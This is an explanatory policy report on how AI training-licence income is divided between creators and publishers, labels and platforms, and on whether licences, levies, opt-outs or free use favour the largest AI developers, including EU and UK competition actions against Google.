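An author whose book will never earn back the rest of its advance is better off with 50% paid directly than with 85% set against the advance. The Guild's clauses include optional wording that requires the publisher to pass on the author's share within 30 days, even if the book hasn't earned back its advance. Authors can add the clauses to existing contracts if the publisher agrees.

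### What do creators get in other fields?

The Anthropic settlement gave authors and publishers of trade books equal shares by default, but set no default for textbooks. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (September 2026) reported that many educational publishers were applying the royalty rate in the author's contract. At a 10% royalty, the author would get about $313 of a $3,127 award and the publisher about $2,814. This split is hard to justify, because a low royalty on a printed textbook partly reflects the cost of producing and selling it, and the publisher had no such costs here. But an author whose contract transferred every right and doesn't mention lawsuits has little basis for challenging it.

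Academic presses aren't much more generous. The Guild says some offer authors 25% of the licence fee. If a press licensed a book with 20 contributors for $5,000 on those terms and split the authors' share equally, each would receive $62.50. The University of Sheffield's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (genAI) and your rights as an academic author* advises academics to check whether a payment is one-off or can recur with later deals.

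Staff journalists in the United States generally have no copyright in their articles, so they have no automatic right to a share of the money. In the EU, the law that gave press publishers their own right over online use also entitles journalists to an "appropriate share" of the income from it. Germany sets the minimum at one third. Le Monde agreed to pass on 25% and has applied this to its AI deals. But a publisher could describe an AI fee as payment for something else, such as a data feed, and owe its journalists nothing under the EU rule. *Remuneration for AI Training* warns that income from training would benefit media companies with large archives, while individual journalists might not receive an appropriate share.

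Freelance journalists may have kept more rights, at least in older work. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that the New York Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by selling their articles to electronic databases without permission. Publishers responded by demanding broader rights in new contracts, so a freelancer's claim today may depend on when she wrote the article.

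No record label seems to have published what percentage of its AI income goes to artists. Session musicians are in the weakest position because they usually earn a session fee and no royalty from the label. Their American union, the AFM, launched a campaign in October 2026 for consent, credit and payment when labels license recordings to AI companies. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reports that the union was about to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November.

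Equity is a particular worry because the major labels sought stakes in AI music start-ups. The labels' shares in Spotify are a precedent. When Warner sold its shares in 2018, it credited part of the proceeds to artists' accounts, so artists who hadn't earned back their advances received no cash. Sony paid its artists whether or not they had earned back their advances.

The stock-photo companies Shutterstock and Getty share some of their AI income with photographers, but neither seems to have published what percentage it pays them. Shutterstock pays from its Contributor Fund, and Getty divides money from its image generator partly by the number of pictures and partly by their past sales.

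| Field | Creator's published share |
|---|---|
| Trade books, HarperCollins licence | 50% |
| Academic books, some presses | 25% |
| Textbooks, many publishers' settlement claims | The contract's royalty rate, such as 10% |
| News, German press publishers' right | At least a third |
| News, Le Monde's AI deals | 25%, shared among journalists |
| Recorded music | None found |
| Stock photographs | None found |

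### What do publishers do for their share?

Publishers can reply that they earn their share of the money. They edit the books, supply clean files, and pay advances that authors normally keep even if nobody buys the book. They can also get Microsoft to negotiate, which a single novelist can't.

Publishers also enforce copyright. Publishers Weekly counted roughly ten suits by publishers against AI companies and at least 15 by authors, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). But three authors started the case that produced the biggest payment. One of them, Charles Graeber, told NPR that he had turned down so much work during the lawsuit that he was "much poorer for this settlement" (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

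Authors may also benefit indirectly, through higher advances. Two publishers competing for a manuscript might raise their offers by up to $2,500 if they expect to keep that much AI income from each new book. This argument holds up well when several publishers want a new book, but it doesn't work for a book from 1998, whose author agreed to her advance when nobody expected AI income. It is weakest for books that publishers have stopped selling, and in September 2026 the Guild asked publishers to give up their settlement claims on long out-of-print titles.

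### Rights that creators can't sign away

Legislators can direct money to creators without relying on their contracts. An unwaivable remuneration right, like the one in Belgium's streaming law, stays with a creator even after she sells her copyright. A collecting society pays her directly, so her publisher can't keep the money to recoup her advance.

A right to payment for creators has two main versions. Under the Belgian model, called a residual right, an AI company would still need the publisher's permission but would owe the creator a separate payment. The other version replaces permission with payment, as a levy does. Christophe Geiger, a law professor, favours replacing the EU's opt-out with a scheme that pays authors directly. Similar European schemes sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers, according to Infojustice.

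American online radio shows how much direct payment can matter. Stations that don't let listeners choose the songs can use recordings under a statutory licence, and the law fixes how the royalties are divided. Of every $100 that the society SoundExchange distributes, $50 goes to the owner of the recording, usually a label, $45 to the featured artists, and $5 to funds for session musicians and backing singers. On-demand services such as Spotify pay the label. An artist whose contract gives her 20% receives nothing from each $100 paid to the label until her share has repaid her advance.

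Publishers and producers tend to contest these payments. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law couldn't presume that film directors had transferred their right to compensation for private copying to the producer. Three years later it ruled against a Belgian scheme that gave publishers half the compensation for photocopying without requiring them to pass any of it on to authors. Publishers lobbied for a change, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive let countries give publishers a share again. A law for AI would therefore need to state the creators' percentage, because otherwise much of the money could go to publishers and producers.

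A residual right doesn't make AI companies willing to pay more in total. Suppose a company would pay at most $5,000 for a book and the law reserves $1,500 of that for the author. The publisher can then charge no more than $3,500. If the author's contract gives her half of the publisher's fee, she ends up with $3,250 instead of the $2,500 she would get without the right. A staff journalist whose contract gives him nothing would get $1,500 instead of zero from the same $5,000, so the right helps creators most when their contracts give them the smallest share. For new work, an employer or publisher could recover some of the cost by offering lower pay, but it can't do that for work it has already bought.

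In the French *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) rejected replacing the power to refuse use of a work with a mere right to payment. They wanted payment to be proportional as a rule but accepted flat fees at first. Their objection applies to a levy but not to a residual right, which leaves the power to refuse intact. But that power belongs to the rightsholder, so a novelist who has sold her copyright gains little when it is preserved.

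### The Amsterdam paper

Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, examined what human rights law requires on paying creators for AI training in her October 2026 paper, *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*. She was responding to people who call payment a human right of creators while supporting rules that pay whoever owns the copyright. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, gives the example of the European Parliament, which in March 2026 called AI providers' widespread copyright violations a breach of "creators' fundamental rights". Izyumenko thinks it is fair for creators to share in the value of AI, but she objects that stronger copyright may benefit publishers, labels and film studios without improving creators' pay.

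She relies on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to benefit from the protection of their "moral and material interests" in works of which they are the author. A record company isn't an author in this sense, even if it owns thousands of copyrights. The UN committee that monitors the treaty took the same view in 2005, saying that companies' intellectual property doesn't have the status of a human right. On this reading, a licence fee that the publisher keeps doesn't help fulfil the right in Article 15, however large it is.

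Izyumenko then tests two remedies, a general AI levy for culture and a legal right to a small payment for each creator. Rijo reports that she finds a weakness in each, and the treaty itself suggests some likely problems. It protects people's interests in works they have already made, and a levy that pays for new work, like Mistral's, does little for those interests. The Dutch Council for Culture's proposed levy would pay both creators and the wider cultural sector, so only part of it would clearly serve those interests (Gore-Langton, 2026, *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say*). Senftleben argues that funds run by collecting societies can still pay individual creators directly, though not necessarily the ones whose books trained the model.

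A residual right pays the right people, but perhaps too little. The UN committee linked authors' material interests to an adequate standard of living, and a small payment would contribute little to that. The committee also accepted that a one-off payment can be enough, which helps publishers because a generous advance may already have given a novelist what the treaty requires.

*Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the same article and other human rights provisions. It argues that authors must receive adequate payment for commercial uses of their work unless there is a strong reason not to pay them, and that human creators should hold the right. Neither argument has much legal force in the United States, which signed the covenant but never ratified it.

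### People without a publisher

Most people whose words and pictures trained AI models never had a publisher, so contracts with publishers are irrelevant to them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that creators of web content receive no money outside licensing deals.

Reddit's terms give the company a royalty-free licence to its users' posts and let it license them to others. An unwaivable right to payment could override those terms, since users couldn't give it up by clicking "I agree". But many comments are too short or ordinary for copyright to protect.

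Users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, couldn't take their work back either. When the site announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts.

Wikipedia's editors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Hollich (2026) warns in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* that stricter licences make works less usable for other people while doing little to prevent AI use. The Wikimedia Foundation does sell AI companies a faster, more reliable feed of Wikipedia, but the money supports the Foundation, not individual editors. That may suit many editors, who volunteered to build an encyclopedia that the Foundation keeps running.

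A professional photographer who uploads a picture to Shutterstock can receive a share of the revenue when the company licenses it for AI training. If she posts the same picture publicly on Instagram to attract clients, the terms give Meta a royalty-free licence, and Meta trains its models on public posts without paying her.

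## Which payment schemes favour the largest companies?

Individually negotiated licences favour the largest companies most, among both AI developers and rightsholders. Free use and a levy on revenue are both much easier on small developers, but free use leaves most creators with nothing. Developers entering the market must also pay for chips and engineers, which for a general-purpose model have so far cost much more than payment for works.

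Suppose a rightsholder sells training rights to its catalogue for $500 million. That price is 2.5% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but ten times annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. A 3% levy on revenue would cost the developer $600 million and the start-up $1.5 million. The large developer does better with the catalogue price, because it pays $100 million less and the start-up can't afford to compete.

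The rightsholder could charge the start-up less, since a second copy of the files costs almost nothing. Gans's *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point, that one firm's use of training data doesn't use it up, so rivals go without only if somebody withholds it. But a $200,000 licence isn't worth signing if each side spends $300,000 on lawyers. A large customer that learns the start-up's price will also ask why it is paying 2,500 times as much.

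### Individual deals and exclusivity

A start-up is worse off when a competitor holds an exclusive licence than when licences are expensive, because it can't buy the works at any price. Suppose an archive of medical articles would add $30 million to a large developer's profit if its rivals had the archive too, and $50 million if they didn't. The developer would pay up to $20 million extra for exclusivity. If five start-ups would each pay $1 million for an ordinary licence, the publisher could earn up to $15 million more by selling only to the large developer. With 30 such start-ups, it would earn more by selling to everyone. Exclusivity is therefore most tempting to publishers when a market is young and has few small customers.

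Kristelia García argues in ProMarket that exclusive deals are already creating "data moats", and cites OpenAI's agreement with News Corp as an example of privileged access. There is little public evidence of full exclusivity. Informa's deal with Microsoft was non-exclusive, and Reddit has sold access to both Google and OpenAI. But Peukert (2025) points out in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that volume discounts and early access can have much the same effect. In July 2024, Reddit blocked search engines that hadn't accepted its terms, which left Google as the only major search engine showing new Reddit posts. Reddit said the block was unrelated to its Google deal.

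The stakes that the major record labels sought in Suno and Udio could also lead to unequal treatment, because a label that owns part of one music generator has a reason to offer competing generators worse terms.

Peukert expects consolidation among publishers as well as AI firms. If a contract costs $100,000 to negotiate, that is $10 per book for a publisher with 10,000 titles but $100,000 for an author with one book, so small presses would have a reason to sell themselves to larger ones. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) catalogued deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most paid nothing to the original creators. Sag argues that such deals don't prove licensing works, because a few large contracts can't supply text on the scale of the internet.

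### Do licences entrench the companies that buy them?

Lemley and Noti-Victor, two American law professors, argue that payment schemes do favour the largest companies. Each licence a developer buys makes it easier for a court to count lost licence fees against fair use, including in cases against its rivals. OpenAI trained its early models without paying, while a company that starts now may face a judge who expects it to pay for all its training material from the beginning. A large developer can therefore gain by paying for material it might have had for free, provided that this hurts newcomers more than it hurts the developer.

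Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence" and give a precedent from music. Streaming services did not object for almost a decade to a royalty that arguably charged them twice, and Congress then made it compulsory with little controversy. They admit the motive is hard to prove, because a company may only want legal certainty. They want judges to give existing licences little weight in fair use cases, which would help Lemley's clients Anthropic and Stability AI.

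Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent hurts a start-up only if somebody sues the start-up. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of success. It is worth $30 million on average against a company that could pay $100 million, but only $600,000 against one with $2 million left in the bank, which is less than the cost of suing. Consistent with this, the defendants Jing lists are almost all technology giants and well-funded companies such as Midjourney and Suno. Research on patent lawsuits found a similar pattern, with a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash roughly doubling its odds of being sued by firms that own patents but make nothing.

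Jing is probably right about most small companies, but Ross Intelligence is an exception. Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020, and Ross closed the following year, blaming the cost of the case. A plaintiff that competes with a start-up benefits from closing it even if there is no money to collect. Jing also thinks investors won't worry much, because they know that owners rarely sue poor companies. But venture investors fund start-ups for the chance that one becomes enormous, which would also make it worth suing.

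The acquiescence theory also depends on judges counting lost licence fees as market harm, which Alsup and Chhabria refused to do. No study from 2026 seems to have measured whether licensing has reduced the number of new AI developers, so both sides argue from incentives, lists of lawsuits and comparisons with other industries.

### Data costs and computing costs

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building a system with 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj) puts their retail price at about $10 billion. Based on PLS's figures, all known AI data licensing since 2023, by every company, totals about a third of that.

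Azoulay and colleagues, following the economist David Teece, argue that when others can copy an invention, the firms that profit are those that control whatever else the product needs. For AI they list six of these assets: computing, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from users. They expect a few large companies to control most of them and newcomers to build applications on other firms' models. They add that if courts require licences, only well-funded developers may be able to assemble good training data.

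This forecast is based on earlier industries, not on a test of what happened in AI, and it assumes that the six assets stay scarce. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper ways of adapting existing models could give smaller firms a better chance.

Peukert's study for the European Parliament cites a breakdown of the development costs of several leading models. Hardware accounted for 47% to 65%, staff for 29% to 49% and energy for 2% to 6%. The breakdown doesn't list data separately, which understates how large a cost it might become, because developers took most of it without paying. If they had to pay anything close to what Kandpal and Raffel estimate it would cost to write the text again, data would be by far the largest cost.

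The comparison also depends on what a newcomer is building. If a general-purpose model costs $1 billion in chips and staff and $50 million in licences, cheaper licences would barely reduce the total. A company adapting an open model for hospitals might spend $200,000 on computing and need $2 million of medical journals, so the licence would be the barrier.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that data isn't currently a barrier, because developers can get it from open collections or buy it. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, disagrees, because large firms combine data from their own users, licensed data, public data, and synthetic data that their models generate, and each kind makes the others more useful. Data from a firm's own users, such as Google's records of what people search for and click on, is probably the hardest kind for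 a start-up to get, and no scheme for paying authors would change that.

### One buyer, one seller

Concentration among AI developers can also reduce what creators earn. Suppose three photographers could each produce a set of pictures worth €350 to a developer, and the sets would cost €100, €200 and €300 to make. The developer is the only buyer and offers everyone the same price. At €300 it gets all three sets and gains €150. At €200 it gets two and gains €300, so it offers €200. The third photographer doesn't take the pictures, although they would have been worth more than they cost. A rival buyer could have made an offer for that third set.

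*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens even if creators have strong copyright and negotiating costs nothing. In its model, the developer wants representative data, and the gap between what creators are paid and what would be best for society is widest for the most original creators. A collective intermediary solves both problems by bargaining for all creators and paying each according to their contribution. But the model assumes that the intermediary has full information and always acts in creators' interests, conditions that a collecting society would find hard to meet.

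A society that represents nearly all creators also has market power. It can offer a start-up the same terms as Google, but the start-up can't buy elsewhere if those terms are bad. In the United States, courts supervise the largest music societies for this reason. Under a court settlement dating from 1941, ASCAP must license anyone who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. AI licences would need similar supervision.

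Jing also warns that a society with standard contracts and a legal department can pursue many small developers cheaply, so companies that were never worth suing individually might become targets. Fagan (2026) suggests using a standard, non-exclusive licence only where bargaining fails and losing valuable works would make models noticeably worse.

### Levies and open models

A levy set at the same percentage of revenue for every company can take a much larger share of a start-up's profit than of a large company's. At 3%, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $2.5 million in profit would lose 60% of its profit, while a company with $20 billion in revenue and $8 billion in profit would lose 7.5%. Many start-ups make no profit and would still have to pay. An allowance would help. For example, charging only revenue above $20 million would reduce the start-up's bill from $1.5 million to $900,000.

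A revenue levy could also favour a search company over a firm that sells only chatbot subscriptions, if the law didn't count revenue from ads shown beside AI answers.

Peukert's study examines how competition changes the effect of a royalty. His model summarises competition in one number, κ, between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more competition. A royalty rate of *r* multiplies the amount of AI that people use by

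(1 − *r*) / (1 − *κr*)

A 5% royalty reduces use by about 0.5% if κ is 0.9 and by 2.6% if κ is 0.5, where a lower κ means a more concentrated market. Because the royalty reduces use more in concentrated markets, Peukert wants strict competition enforcement alongside a statutory licence. In his main simulation, AI firms as a group earn $2.3 billion a year under that licence, compared with $1.3 billion when they bargain for licences on equal terms. But the model takes the amount of competition as given, so it can't be used to predict whether a levy would bring in new companies.

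Developers who give their models away need separate treatment because they cannot recover a fixed catalogue price. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, in Tech Policy Press, cites a Mozilla report which found that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. If AI revenue were $100 billion, a 3% levy would raise $3 billion, with only $120 million coming from open models.

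Exempting free models from payment is good for competition but less good for creators, who may lose work to those models as well. An exemption also needs limits. Azoulay and colleagues think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" giant that releases its models to weaken its rivals. Such a company might deserve an exemption because it helps smaller firms, but it would be strange for one of the richest companies in the world to owe creators nothing because it makes its money from something else. Open Future's proposal would at least charge anyone who sells access to the model.

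### Opt-outs, attribution and free use

Opt-outs give an advantage to companies that collected data early. A developer that crawled the web in 2021 still has pages that a newcomer can't crawl today. The advantage is smaller for old web pages, because anyone can download them from Common Crawl, and larger for a company's own collections. Newcomers can still crawl sites that use robots.txt to block crawlers by name, because the site owners won't have heard of theirs.

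Complying with opt-outs mostly requires software and staff, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Among rightsholders, those with technical staff benefit most. Peukert cites research finding that a few of them, such as stock-photo sites, account for most use of existing opt-out tools.

Attribution has high fixed costs too. A $2 million audit would take 4% of revenue from the start-up with $50 million, but 0.01% from the company with $20 billion. A regulator could require audits only of large developers and let smaller ones divide their payments by a simpler rule. Warner's ownership of Sureel raises a separate problem about who controls the tools that measure attribution.

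Free use removes the licence fee for everyone. Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that the limits of copyright help prevent monopoly and that weakening them for AI would strengthen the biggest technology companies. The blog Copyhype (2025) replies that they misidentify the cause of the concentration. Both have a point, because an extra fee can make it harder for new companies to enter the market even if it isn't the main obstacle.

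Training can cost developers money even when they don't have to pay for a licence. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer may train on books if it buys a copy of each. If buying and scanning cost $20 per book, a million books would cost $20 million, or 40% of the start-up's revenue and 0.1% of the large developer's.

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, models when free use is better than full copyright. In the model, one AI provider uses works from many content owners, and there are too many works to negotiate over in advance. People who buy the AI product can sometimes get a work's content from it without paying the owner. If that happens 20% of the time, the owner's profit from an existing work falls by 20%. Free use does better when the works together make training much cheaper and the expected harm to owners is small.

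Gans finds that a third rule can do better than both. Under this rule, the developer trains on everything, and owners can later recover their lost profits if their losses exceed a threshold. Gans's model has only one AI provider, so it can't show how any rule affects entry. The third rule also works only if the provider can afford the claims when they arrive, and a small company might prefer a levy it can predict.

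| Scheme | Effect among AI developers | Effect among rightsholders |
|---|---|---|
| Individual deals | Strongly favour large companies, especially if exclusive | Strongly favour large archives |
| Collective licence | Fairly neutral if the price follows revenue | Helps small owners, but gives one seller a lot of power |
| Revenue levy | Favours small and open developers, and perhaps companies that bundle AI with other products | Includes small owners and takes away large ones' power to refuse |
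| Opt-outs | Favour companies with older collections | Favour owners with technical staff |
| Attribution | Favours companies that can afford audits | Favours whoever controls the tool |
| Free use | Removes licence fees but not computing costs | Leaves money mainly for owners of paywalled or live content |

### Google and the publishers

Google has an advantage that none of these schemes removes. Suppose a newspaper gets half of its readers from Google Search, and Google's AI answers reduce those visits by 15%, a loss of 7.5% of all its readers. If the newspaper can keep its articles out of the AI answers only by leaving Search, it would lose 50% of its readers to avoid losing 7.5%. So it stays, and Google doesn't need to pay. A rival that must buy a licence for the same articles then has a cost that Google doesn't.

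Researchers still disagree about how many readers publishers lose to AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, reviews several studies in which the summaries reduced clicks to other sites. Peukert cites an early comparison of the US with the EU in which overall traffic to American news sites stayed stable after AI Overviews launched.

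Britain has gone furthest in separating search from AI. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers, training and fine-tuning. The CMA had first proposed a narrower training opt-out, but added fine-tuning after publishers warned that Google could otherwise avoid the rule. None of the requirements that ICLE describes sets a price. Google announced an opt-out in June, according to *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026).

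In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work without adequate payment or a real way to refuse, and whether it gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get on similar terms. The Commission then asked publishers to comment on Google's opt-out by 28 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that their answers may decide whether the opt-out is enough.

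In late October, five French publishers' groups added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission doesn't seem to have reached a decision by the start of December.

France's competition authority has been more willing to push for payment. In July 2026 it ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with publishers over news content. A French press association has since asked the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

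ICLE thinks these authorities are protecting the wrong people. A small AI company's summaries could take just as many readers from a newspaper, and competition law would offer no remedy because the company isn't dominant. ICLE would leave payment to copyright law and have competition authorities protect rival AI firms, which have no search engine to put their answers in front of users. The Commission has also acted on that concern, with a July order reported in Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

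ICLE is right that competition law can't guarantee every publisher a payment. But paying publishers is harder to separate from protecting competition in AI than ICLE suggests, because unpaid access to articles could give Google an advantage over its AI rivals.

### Can publishers bargain together?

A separate opt-out solves only part of the newspaper's problem. If the newspaper opts out and its competitors don't, Google can answer the same question from their articles, and readers still won't click. Publishers would have much more bargaining power if they refused together, but competitors who agree on a price or a boycott generally break competition law in Britain, the EU and the United States.

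Publishers can instead cooperate on standards, as the SPUR coalition (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) does. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph founded it in early 2026 to develop shared technical standards and licensing frameworks. It doesn't appear to negotiate prices for its members. Newspapers that adopt the same file format and each state their own price in it are probably complying with competition law, but they would probably be running a cartel if they agreed that nobody would accept less than 1p per article.

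Legislators and courts can allow publishers to negotiate or license their work jointly. Australia's 2021 news bargaining law lets publishers negotiate together with large platforms, and Danish publishers bargain with technology companies through one collecting society. A US bill to give news publishers a similar exemption from antitrust law never passed. American publishers can point to a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that a blanket music licence isn't automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single songwriter could offer the same product. That argument is stronger for a licence covering thousands of publications than for an agreement among five publishers.

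Joint bargaining could still hurt small AI companies if publishers set their price based on what Google can pay. A minimum fee of £20 million would be trivial for Google but four times the revenue of a start-up that earns £5 million. The Internet Licensing Collective avoided this problem by tying Yahoo's fee to revenue, and SPUR could include the same option in its standard terms without telling any member what percentage to charge.
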